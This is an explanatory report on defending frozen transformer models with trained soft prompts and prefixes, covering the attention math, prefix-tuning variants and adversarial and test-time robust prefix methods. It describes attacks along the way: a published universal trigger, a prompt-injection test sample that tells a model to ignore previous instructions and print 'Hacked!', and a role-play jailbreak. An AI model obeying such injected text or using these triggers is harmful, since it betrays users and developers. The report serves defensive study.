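# Defending frozen transformers with trained prompts and prefixes

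## Frozen models, small trainable parts and the attacks they face

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, a type of neural network. A laboratory first trains a transformer, at great expense, on a very large body of text or images, which is called pretraining. Other people then adapt it to their own tasks. Attackers can cause a pretrained transformer to make mistakes, for instance with a misspelt word or an instruction hidden in a web page. One family of defences adds a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) to the model's input, or to the input of each of its layers, and trains only those vectors. The pretrained model is called frozen because its weights stay fixed during this training.

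### From a sentence to hidden states

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the transformer's design, and its main parts are still in use. To process the sentence "I remember this film", a program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each word here as one token. The model then uses a table to convert each token into a vector called an embedding, which had 512 numbers in the original transformer. It also adds a signal for each token's position, because otherwise word order would make no difference.

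The four embeddings pass through a stack of layers. The original transformer has six layers, and GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI language model used in several of the experiments below, has 24. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per position. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states or, in some papers, activations. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "film" carries only that word and its position, while higher up it also carries information about the rest of the sentence. The model uses the top hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. To classify sentiment with such a model, one can add a question after the review and check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely next token.

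Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update "film", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, which gives four scores. It divides them by the square root of the key's length d, and a function named softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the four value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions together:

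Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If the weights for "film" are 0.1 for "I", 0.6 for "remember", 0.1 for "this" and 0.2 for "film", the output at "film" consists mostly of the value vector of "remember". The layer runs several of these computations in parallel, adds the result to the input vector, and passes each position through a small feed-forward network.

Models that generate text also mask later positions, so "remember" can receive information from "I" but not from "film". Tokens at the start of the sequence can therefore affect every token after them. Trained prompts and some of the attacks rely on this.

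### Full fine-tuning and what can replace it

Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight of the model may change. For each training example, a loss function measures how wrong the output is. The training program computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

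Full fine-tuning produces a second model as large as the first, and each further task needs another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a hundred fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 terabytes, compared with about 354 gigabytes for one shared model with a hundred small add-ons. Hardening a model through full fine-tuning likewise leaves its owner with another full-size model to store and run. The alternatives, collectively called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, add new weights that often make up well under 1% of the model, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025).

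An ordinary prompt is text placed before the input, and its embeddings come from the model's own table. A soft prompt consists of trained vectors placed where word embeddings would go, and these vectors need not match any real word. Prompt tuning, proposed by Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trains a soft prompt at the model's input only. If the prompt P has five vectors and the sentence X has four tokens, the model receives the nine vectors [P; X] and processes them as usual. During training, the gradient passes back through the whole frozen model, but only P is updated. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, report that training has difficulty converging and depends on the starting vectors and the learning rate.

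A deep prompt also puts trained vectors at one or more layers inside the model. Its best-known form is prefix-tuning, from Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which adds trained key and value vectors at the start of the sequence in every attention layer. Real tokens attend to these vectors as if they were "virtual tokens". Li and Liang started from the observation that putting "Barack" before a gap makes "Obama" much more probable without changing any weights. A trained prefix is meant to steer the model in the same way for a whole task.

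An adapter is a small trained network inserted into each layer. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version with two adapters per layer. Each one compresses the hidden state into a much shorter vector, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to full length and adds it to the original hidden state. The adapter's weights start near zero, so at first the hidden state passes through almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the adapters changed the hidden state too much at the start.

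LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. An input x then produces Wx + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with its original behaviour. After training, an engineer can add BA to W, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Adapters and prompts still slow the model after training, because adapters add computation and prompts add positions.

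*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard method for ordinary adaptation, adapters as rarely used, and both prompt tuning and prefix-tuning as niche. The case for using prompts as a defence is that they keep the protection separate from the model. Yang and Liu (2022) point out in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* that most defences for text classifiers require changing the model itself or adding a detector. Either one gives up much of what made a small prefix attractive.

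### Four threats

The attacks differ mainly in who is hostile and which part of the input that person controls.

In the first kind of attack, the attacker may make only slight changes to a single input. Its meaning stays the same to a person, but the model gets it wrong. In an example from Yang and Liu, changing one m in "remember" to a k flips the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Changing "one from the heart" to "One from te hart" has the same effect. Other attacks of this kind swap in synonyms or rephrase the sentence. For images, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes changes that people cannot see but that fool the best image classifiers of the time with high probability. For example, a photograph of a cat might be labelled "dog" after a tiny shift in the brightness of its pixels.

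A universal trigger is one short string that causes errors when added to many different inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know the input, only to be able to add a few words to it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found such strings with a search that starts from "the the the" and repeatedly replaces those words with others that push a batch of positive reviews towards the label "negative". The search ended at "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. That classifier was an older kind of network, but the same search also found working triggers for GPT-2. Anyone can copy a published trigger, and triggers often work on models other than the one used to find them. These triggers look like gibberish, so simple checks can catch them.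 *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) therefore searches for triggers that read naturally.

Prompt injection targets models that read documents for a user. The user is honest, but the data, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file, contains hostile instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless test case. A user asks the model to correct the grammar of a short text about running a marathon, and the text ends with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and print "Hacked!". The model should treat that last sentence as more text to correct.

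In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the developer trained the model not to give. Many early jailbreaks presented the request as part of a role-play. Suppose a developer has trained a quiz assistant never to reveal the answers. A player asks it to play a retired quizmaster reading the old answer sheet to his grandchildren, and the assistant complies.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both arrive as text, but they need different defences. Printing "Hacked!" is acceptable if the user asks for it, so a defence against injection has to make the model's behaviour depend on where an instruction appears in the input. For jailbreaks, the behaviour has to depend on what the user is really asking for.

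### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. In the example from Wallace and colleagues, these were 86.2% and 29.1%, counting only positive reviews. A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is specified. The same classifier's robust accuracy was 46% against a one-word trigger and 13% against a ten-word trigger.

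Studies of prompt injection and jailbreaks usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the result the attacker wants, so lower is better. Researchers have to decide what counts as success. In the marathon test, Chen and colleagues count any reply that begins with "hacked". The attack success rate is not just one minus robust accuracy, because an injected sentence may fail to produce "Hacked!" and still ruin the corrected paragraph, which would count as a failed attack. Careful studies therefore also report how useful the defended model's answers are.

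The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Running a fixed list of known attacks is an easy way to test a defence, but those attacks predate the defence, were often written against other models, and may resemble attacks the designers used in training. A real attacker can look at the defence and try something else. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker should build it after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how the defence works.

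A white-box attacker has the model's weights, including any trained vectors used as a defence, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which is often enough for an attack to succeed. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a second language model acts as the attacker by writing a prompt, reading the reply and revising the prompt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares non-adaptive and adaptive attacks on AI agents that browse the web. The non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack, while the adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries to improve them.

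The record of defences under such tests is poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they tested, most of them for image classifiers. Almost all of the original papers had included some form of adaptive attack, but a common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Running a fixed list of old attacks is still worthwhile, because a defence that fails against them needs no further testing, but a pass is weak evidence. Results in the rest of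 this report therefore deserve more trust when they come from adaptive attacks than when they come from a fixed list.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The most direct way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the model fail. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form:

minimise over θ: E [ maximise over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

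Here x is an input, y its correct label, and θ the weights that training may change. L is the loss, E the average over the data, δ a change to the input, and S the set of changes the attacker may use. For images, S might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a small fixed amount.

The inner half is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches for the permitted alteration that makes the loss as large as possible. Mądry and colleagues do this with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in S and computes how the loss depends on the input. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left S, and repeats. The outer half is ordinary training on the altered inputs, which changes θ so that the loss is low even on the worst alteration found. Old alterations stop working as the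 model changes, so the attack has to run again at every training step, which makes adversarial training slow.

If the loss were small for every alteration in S, no permitted attack could succeed. But the inner search finds only an approximate worst case, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained against a weak attack will not resist a stronger one. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that, for language models, only training that optimises attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the loop covered. The search is harder for text than for images because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. The researcher must either search through actual substitutions, which is slow, or shift the embeddings, which may produce vectors that no real text has. For injections and jailbreaks, even S is hard to specify, because the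 attacker may use almost any text.

With a frozen model the formula is the same, except that θ contains only the soft prompt or prefix. The attack still runs against the whole network, but training can adjust only a few added vectors, which may be a serious handicap. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A frozen transformer has plenty of capacity, but pretraining has already set its weights, and the added vectors can only change how the model uses them.

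## How trained vectors at each layer steer a frozen model

Trained vectors can enter a frozen transformer through attention without changing its weights. An attention layer averages over whatever keys and values are present, using the same calculation whether they come from text or from training. Prompt tuning, prefix-tuning and P-tuning v2 all depend on this, but they differ in where the trained vectors enter and therefore in how many frozen layers are between those vectors and the output.

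### What each design stores and computes

Prompt tuning stores a single matrix with one row for each vector of the soft prompt. Lester and colleagues used T5, a family of Google language models, and each row has 4,096 numbers in the largest model. The rows pass through the layers like the embeddings of real tokens, so frozen weights produce every key and value that the prompt contributes. The gradient must pass back through all those layers to reach the matrix.

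In T5, the prompt's hidden states also depend on the text, because the encoder does not mask later positions. Lester and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the model can adapt its representation of the task to each example. In a model that masks later positions, such as GPT-2, the text cannot affect a prompt placed before it. The prompt's keys and values are therefore the same for every input and limited to those the frozen layers can produce from some set of input vectors.

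Prefix-tuning removes that limit because it stores each layer's prefix keys and values and trains them directly. In GPT-2 medium, each key and value has 1,024 numbers, so one prefix position takes 49,152 numbers across the 24 layers. As *Probing via Prompting* (2022) explains, the model never computes hidden states for the prefix positions, so they need no queries. The gradient reaches each layer's prefix keys and values directly from that layer's attention, without passing down to the input.

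This also affects how much computation the model does. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of vector for Qwen3-30B, an open language model from Alibaba. A soft prompt of 100 vectors raised the average number of positions the model processed from 153 to 253, while a prefix of 100 vectors left it at 153.

Some descriptions of prefix-tuning instead place one trained vector s at each prefix position of a layer and let the layer's own matrices turn it into a key, W_K s, and a value, W_V s. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it this way in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. The key determines how much attention the position attracts and the value determines what it adds to the output, so one vector has to determine both. Wang and colleagues give this conflict as a reason why long prefixes fail to use all the directions available to them.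 Li and Liang's version avoids the conflict by learning keys and values directly, so training can change one without changing the other.

*P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) extends deep prompts from text generation to classification and tagging. Tagging labels every token, for example to mark which words make up a person's name. Like prefix-tuning, the method adds trained vectors at the start of the sequence in every layer. It also trains a small linear classifier that predicts labels from the top hidden states. The classifier has a few thousand weights, which start from random values, and the gradient passes through it to reach the prompts. For plain classification, using the classifier made little difference. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, RoBERTa-large reached 84.8% accuracy with the classifier and 84.6% when it produced the label as a word. But the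 older approach of producing labels as words does not suit tagging.

### Splitting the attention output

What a prefix does inside one layer can be worked out exactly. Take one attention head, meaning one of the parallel attention computations in the layer, and one token. Let s₁, s₂, … be that token's scores with the content tokens (the real tokens of the input), where a score is the dot product of query and key divided by √d. Let v₁, v₂, … be the content tokens' values. Without a prefix, the output is

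o = Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / C, where C = Σ exp(sᵢ)

Now add prefix positions with scores t₁, t₂, … and values u₁, u₂, …, and let R = Σ exp(tⱼ). Softmax divides by the new total:

new output = (Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ + Σ exp(tⱼ) uⱼ) / (C + R)

The first sum is C times the old output o. The second is R times m, where m is the average of the prefix values weighted by softmax over the prefix scores alone. With a = R / (C + R), this becomes

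new output = (1 − a) o + a m

Here a is the share of the token's attention that goes to the prefix's trained vectors. The result comes from *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021). *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives the same split for prompt tuning.

Suppose two content tokens have attention scores of 1 and 0. Since exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, their weights are 2.72/3.72 = 0.73 and 1/3.72 = 0.27. If we add one prefix vector with score 2, its exponential is 7.39, so it gets 7.39/11.11 = 0.67 of the attention, and the content tokens' weights fall to 0.24 and 0.09. Both weights shrink by the same factor, so the first token still gets 2.72 times as much weight as the second.

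The shrinking can be enough to reverse the sign of an output. If one entry of the value vectors is +1 for the first token and −1 for the second, the original output for that entry is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. A prefix value of −1 changes it to 0.33 × 0.46 − 0.67, or about −0.51.

He and colleagues point out that a prefix closely resembles an adapter. The prefix keys act as the matrix that compresses the vector, softmax is the nonlinear function, and the prefix values expand the result again. The number of prefix vectors corresponds to the width of the adapter's narrow middle layer, so a prefix of five vectors can only add mixtures of the same five values in each head, whatever the input. However, an adapter adds its full result to the hidden state, while a prefix's contribution replaces part of the original attention output. Adapters can also be placed after the feed-forward network, whereas a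 prefix only changes attention.

Before training begins, LoRA leaves the model unchanged, but a prefix with any finite attention score already takes some attention from the text. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore place prefix-tuning among the methods that do not start from the pretrained model.

The fixed ratio between content tokens' attention weights holds for one head with a given query and keys, but not for the whole network. Once the first layer's outputs change, the second layer computes different queries and keys from them, so its relative attention to content tokens can change too. Wang and colleagues removed the prefix from the last layer's attention weights in prefix-tuned models and rescaled the rest. The resulting pattern over the real tokens differed markedly from the original model's. *On the Role of Attention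 in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) shows how training a prompt at the input can help attention pick out relevant tokens, even in a one-layer model. A later section covers the formal limits.

Experiments on Google's Gemma 2, a model with about two billion weights, fit this account. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained prompts and prefixes to label online comments, then blocked all attention to the trained vectors. Performance fell back to the level of the untrained starting instruction, so the gain comes through attention. They also replaced the prefix with one fixed shift, the average change it makes to the hidden state. Adding this shift at every generated token recovered only about 9% of the prefix's gain, while a small learned map that computed a different correction from each hidden state recovered up to 79%. A useful prefix evidently does more than push every input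 in the same direction, which is broadly what the split predicts, since both a and m depend on the token's query.

### Long inputs

The ratio a/(1 − a) equals R/C, so a prefix loses influence as C grows. If there are 1,000 content tokens, each with score 0, then C is 1,000. The prefix vector that took 67% of the attention in the small example now gets 7.39/1,007.39, or 0.7%. To restore its old share, the prefix would need either to raise the vector's score from 2 to about 7.6 or to include about 270 copies of it.

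A defensive prefix trained on film reviews of a few dozen words might do little on a report of several thousand. An attacker who can add text to the input may be able to weaken the prefix's effect just by making the input longer, without knowing anything about the trained vectors.

C depends on the tokens' scores as well as their number. Suppose two of the 1,000 tokens score 1 and 0 as before, and the other 998 score −8. Together, those 998 add only 0.33 to C, and the prefix keeps 0.65 of the attention. In a long document, the prefix will lose most of its attention in heads that spread attention evenly, but may lose very little in heads that concentrate on a few tokens. Training on long inputs can also raise the prefix keys' scores. Finding out how much a given prefix is weakened therefore requires measuring it on inputs as long as those it will be used with.

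### Getting a prefix to train well

Li and Liang found that updating the prefix directly was unstable and gave slightly worse results, so they reparameterised it. They trained a smaller matrix together with a feed-forward network that expands each row to full size. Each row represents one prefix position and has 512 numbers in the table-to-text experiments. After training, the engineer runs the network once, saves the keys and values it produces, and discards both the network and the small matrix.

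The network is temporary but large. Even a single matrix that turns 512 numbers into the 49,152 that GPT-2 medium needs would have 25 million weights, about a hundred times as many as a finished prefix of five positions. Liu and colleagues found that the network improved results on some datasets but had no effect or worsened them on others. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts at the input without such a network.

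A prefix's starting values matter most when training data are scarce. Li and Liang got poor results with random values, and those results varied a lot from run to run. They did much better by passing real words through the frozen model and copying the keys and values it computed for them. The prefix then begins as an ordinary text prompt, and training moves it away from there. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated words such as "elephant", but even unrelated words worked better than random values. For soft prompts, Lester and colleagues got the best results by starting from the embeddings of the class labels. With their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, the choice of starting values no longer mattered.

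A longer prefix can store more, up to a point. Li and Liang's results peaked at 10 vectors for describing tables and 200 for summarising news articles, then declined slightly. Beyond the peak, the training loss kept falling, which suggests overfitting. Summarising may have needed a longer prefix partly because of dilution, since the articles were 17 times as long as the tables, but it is also a harder task. Liu and colleagues found that simple classification worked best with fewer than 20 vectors and tagging with around 100.

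Li and Liang also tested whether the prefix needs trained vectors at every layer, by training vectors only at the input and letting the frozen layers compute everything above. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference texts. Ten vectors at the input scored 62.2 and twenty scored 61.9. Since doubling the number of vectors did not help, the input-only version seems to have scored lower because it had no trained vectors in the upper layers.

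The choice of layers also matters. Liu and colleagues added prompts to only some of the 24 layers of BERT-large, an older Google model. For the same number of layers, prompts in the upper layers always gave better results than prompts in the lower ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, prompts in layers 17 to 24 alone came very close to prompts in all 24. These results come from ordinary classification, and a defence against misspellings might need to act in lower layers, where the model is still putting words together from damaged pieces.

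The vectors' position in the sequence had a smaller effect. When Li and Liang moved the trained vectors from the start to between the input and the answer, the best BLEU score fell from 69.7 to 67.9. They attribute this to the attention mask, which lets vectors at the start influence how the model processes both the input and the answer, but lets vectors in the middle influence only the answer.

### Why depth mattered more in small models

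Results from 2021 made prompt tuning look suitable only for large models. Lester and colleagues found that it matched full fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks at 11 billion weights but fell behind at smaller sizes. They used T5, whose pretraining had taught it to fill gaps in text and begin every output with a special marker. They doubted that a prompt alone could override this behavior, so before freezing the model they trained all of it for another 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation. Without this step, some mid-sized models never produced a valid label on many of the tasks and scored zero, though the largest model did well either way.

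Liu and colleagues then showed that deep prompts close most of the gap in smaller models. These are their accuracies on BoolQ, in percent:

| Model | Weights | Full fine-tuning | Prompts at the input only | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 |
| GLM-xlarge | 2 billion | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| GLM-xxlarge | 10 billion | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

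At 10 billion weights, the three methods performed about equally well. With RoBERTa-large, prompts at the input scored more than 24 points below full fine-tuning, and deep prompts scored about two points below it. The gap was far larger on SQuAD 1.1, where the model has to mark the answer to a question inside a passage. RoBERTa-large's F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 94.6 with full fine-tuning, 94.4 with P-tuning v2, and 12.0 with prompts at the input only.

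Liu and colleagues' conclusion that deep prompts are comparable to full fine-tuning "universally" is a little too strong. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, BERT-large scored 73.5 with P-tuning v2 and 81.9 with full fine-tuning. All of these models are also small or old by present standards. The results still matter for interpreting research on defences, because a soft prompt's weak result on a model of BERT's size may be due to the model's size and the prompt's depth as much as to the defence.

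### A diagnosis from 2025 and a redesign

Deep prompts did very well in 2021, but people have largely stopped using them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor performance on newer language models, which they trace to the softmax. They argue that when the prefix is long compared with the input, *a* is large and the model loses details of the text. When the input is long compared with the prefix, *a* is small and the prefix has little effect. Newer models often generate long chains of reasoning, which makes the second problem worse.

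Their redesign, PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the prefix out of the softmax. The frozen attention output stays at full strength, and the layer adds a separate trained term:

new output = o + φ(q)ᵀM

Here q is the token's query, φ is a simple fixed function applied to each number in q, and M is a trained matrix that replaces the prefix keys and values. The formula does not contain a, so a thousand extra content tokens may change o but do not shrink the added term.

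Wang and colleagues tested PrefixMemory-Tuning on three classification tasks with two open models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, training on one example per class. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, it beat LoRA by 8.1 percentage points and ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4. On a task with 28 emotion labels, Llama 2 reached 45.2% with PrefixMemory-Tuning, 36.2% with LoRA and 5.6% with a prefix of 32 vectors.

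Guessing at random among 28 labels would give 3.6% accuracy, so the prefix had learned almost nothing. That looks more like failed training than a trade-off between prefix and input. The training sets held 6 to 28 examples, whereas Li and Liang used at least 50 and warned that prefixes are sensitive to the learning rate and starting values.

Later results also suggest that prefixes don't generally fail on newer models. Aleksandrov and colleagues report that a prefix of 100 vectors raised Qwen3-30B's F1 on labelling comments from 0.466 to 0.836. With 500 vectors, more than three times the number of input tokens, it still scored 0.805, so a prefix can evidently be longer than the text without preventing the model from using it.

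Wang and colleagues also measured how far each method moves the model's hidden states, using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of hidden states match. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 as the prefix grew from 16 to 64 vectors, while LoRA stayed at 0.998. They suggest that these larger shifts may partly explain the prefix's weak results. But Aleksandrov and colleagues found that meaningless padding also shifts the hidden states a good deal, and that the size of the shift does not indicate whether a prompt is useful. The similarity scores therefore confirm that longer prefixes change the model more, but not that the change is harmful.

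The case for dilution by long inputs is stronger because it follows from the arithmetic of the softmax, though how much dilution matters in a trained model still depends on the attention scores. PrefixMemory-Tuning removes this dilution by moving the prefix out of the softmax. It also replaces the short list of keys and values with a more flexible matrix, which makes it more like an adapter. Wang and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say its parts still need to be tested separately. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell from their comparison with ordinary prefix-tuning how much of the improvement comes from moving the prefix out of the softmax.

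## Training a prefix against altered text, and correcting it at test time

Yang and Liu built the first defence specifically for prefix-tuning. They used GPT-2 medium with a ten-position prefix, which takes up about 2 MB, compared with 725 MB for a fully fine-tuned model. They tried two ways of making the prefix robust while keeping the model frozen. The first was to train the prefix adversarially before use, and the second was to tune an additional prefix on each batch of texts as it arrived. The second method produced much better results, but the attacks used to test it seem to have targeted the model without the added prefix.

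### Three datasets and five attacks

The experiments cover three classification tasks. In SST-2, the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In AG's News, it assigns a news item to one of four topics. In SNLI, it labels the second of two sentences as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither.

GPT-2 gives the label as its next token. For a film review, the input is the review, followed by the fixed question "is this review negative or positive ?" and an answer marker. The marker is the same for every review, so information about a particular review can reach that last position only through attention. An attack succeeds by changing the hidden states at that position.

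Yang and Liu chose five attacks of different types:

- PWWS (probability-weighted word saliency) replaces words with synonyms. It ranks words by how much they matter to the prediction and how far a synonym lowers the probability of the correct label, then replaces them in that order until the label changes.
- TextBugger also looks for the important words, but mostly damages their spelling, for example by splitting a word in two.
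- VIPER replaces characters with others that look similar.
- SCPN rewrites the whole sentence with a different grammatical structure.
- The fifth attack is a universal trigger. In Yang and Liu's example, adding "lifts mates who" to "It's just filler" changes the prediction from negative to positive.

### Adversarial training of the prefix

Yang and Liu used the min-max formula for adversarial training, with the prefix as θ. Their inner search shifts the word embeddings by up to a fixed size instead of trying actual substitutions. They found that the adversarially trained prefix learned slightly faster per pass over the training data than an ordinary one, and generalised slightly better. However, it took much longer to converge in wall-clock time, because each step of the inner search needs a forward and backward pass through the whole of GPT-2.

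They ran the same comparison with full fine-tuning. These are the robust accuracies on SST-2 under PWWS, in percent:

| Training | Full fine-tuning | Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.8 | 16.6 |
| Adversarial | 48.4 | 30.5 |

The prefix started out less robust and gained less, 13.9 percentage points against 23.6. This would be expected if a few trained vectors have too little capacity to resist strong attacks, as Mądry and colleagues found for small image networks. But the result comes from one attack on one dataset with one fairly small model, and the best size of embedding shift may differ between a prefix and a full set of weights.

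*Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data* (2022), which studies financial text, overlooks this comparison when it says that Yang and Liu did not compare prefix-tuning with fine-tuning. Its other criticism, that the attacks do not resemble the noise in real-world data, is fairer. The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary typing errors.

Two variants of adversarial training did worse. The first adds a penalty based on KL divergence, which here measures how much the model's output probabilities for an altered text differ from those for the original. The penalty should teach the model to answer both the same way, but training a prefix with it failed. The second variant avoids the inner search by running an attack on the training texts and adding the altered versions, with their correct labels, to the training data. The resulting prefix overfitted to that attack.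 A prefix trained this way on synonym swaps may therefore not protect against misspellings, and defenders rarely get to choose which attack they face.

### A second prefix for each batch

The test-time method starts from an ordinary trained prefix, P, and leaves it alone. It adds a correction, P′, that depends on the texts the model is reading. The procedure is:

1. Run the training texts through the model with prefix P and keep those it classifies correctly.
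2. For each of these texts, record the hidden state at the answer position in every layer to be corrected.
3. In each of those layers, use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the recorded states vary most. These directions span a subspace, and a matrix Q projects any hidden state onto it.
4. When a batch of test texts arrives, set P′ to zero and run the batch with the prefix P + P′.
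5. Measure how far the hidden states at the answer position lie from the subspace, and adjust P′ by gradient descent to reduce that distance.
6. After a few such steps, classify the batch with P + P′.

If h is the hidden state of one text at layer j, the loss for that layer is

‖h − hQ‖₂

which is the length of the part of h that lies outside the subspace. The loss needs no labels, so the method can run on texts whose correct answer nobody knows. P′ has the same shape as P and the two are added number by number, so the prefix still has ten positions. And because P′ begins at zero, the first pass gives exactly the output of the ordinary prefix.

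A small example shows why this might work. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, and the states of clean texts all lie on the x-axis. The classifier computes the score x + 5y and answers "positive" when it is above zero. A clean positive review sits at (1, 0) and scores 1. An attacker moves it 0.3 off the axis, to (1, −0.3), where it scores −0.5 and the model answers "negative". Moving the state back to the nearest point on the axis, (1, 0), restores the right answer.

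Without the correction, the attacker can change the label by moving the state only about 0.2. A perfect correction removes any movement along y, so the attacker has to move the state by 1 along x. *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022) makes the general argument that projecting onto the subspace of clean data widens the margin, which is the distance between an input and the decision boundary. In the paper's own two-dimensional example, the classifier labels every attacked point correctly after the correction.

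In the same example, the method can't correct an attack that moves the review to (−0.1, 0). The model answers "negative", but the loss is zero because the state still lies on the axis, where clean negative reviews also lie. The loss measures whether a hidden state looks like that of a text the model classifies correctly, not which label is correct.

The designer must also decide which layers to correct. A layer's loss depends only on prefix vectors in that layer and the layers below it. If the loss covers only the lower layers, each gradient step takes less time because it can stop partway up the network, and the corrections still affect the layers above. But the loss then misses errors that appear only in the upper layers.

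### The prefix as a controller

Yang and Liu also interpret their method in terms of optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a system over time. The idea comes from *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (2021), which treats the layers of an image classifier as time steps. The hidden state x_t is the state of the system at step t, and a controller may add a correction u_t before the next layer F_t acts:

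x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t + u_t)

The controller's objective is to minimise a terminal loss, which compares the final state with the correct label, plus a running loss at each layer.

Ordinary training looks for one set of parameters that works well on average and stays the same for every input. This corresponds to open-loop control, like a heater on a timer. Closed-loop control responds to the observed state, like a heater with a thermostat. In this reading, the original prefix P is open-loop and the second prefix P′ is closed-loop.

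At test time, the running loss is the distance from the hidden states to the subspace of clean hidden states. This subspace substitutes for the natural target, the hidden states of the unaltered text, which are unavailable. The label is also unavailable, so there is no terminal loss.

The control view makes it possible to calculate how much of an attack a correction removes, at least in a simplified network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, assume that clean states lie in a flat subspace and that each layer only rotates or reflects the hidden state. They split the attacker's change into a part z∥ inside the subspace and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. After t layers, the squared error is

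(α₀ α₁ … α_{t−1})² ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖²

Each α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on c, the weight of a penalty on large corrections. In a network of two layers with c = 1, the formula gives α₀ = 0.4 and α₁ = 0.5. Their product squared is 0.04, so 4% of the squared error outside the subspace remains, and with c = 0 none of it remains. The second term has no α factor, so the error inside the subspace passes through both layers in full, however strong the controller is.

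A real transformer does much more than rotate its hidden states, and a prefix is a weaker controller than the one in the formula. Chen and colleagues add a separate correction directly to each hidden state, whereas P′ can act only through attention, with ten trained values in each head, and must be the same for every text in the batch. It may therefore not be able to bring all the hidden states back to the subspace, even when that would give the right answers.

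### What the correction achieved

On SST-2, the correction raised robust accuracy from 16.6% to 50.4% under PWWS and from 5.1% to 85.7% under the universal trigger. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about the same. Yang and Liu also report large gains on the other two datasets and when they added the correction to an adversarially trained prefix. An ordinary prefix with the correction withstood PWWS better than an adversarially trained prefix without it, and slightly better than the adversarially trained full model, which scored 48.4%.

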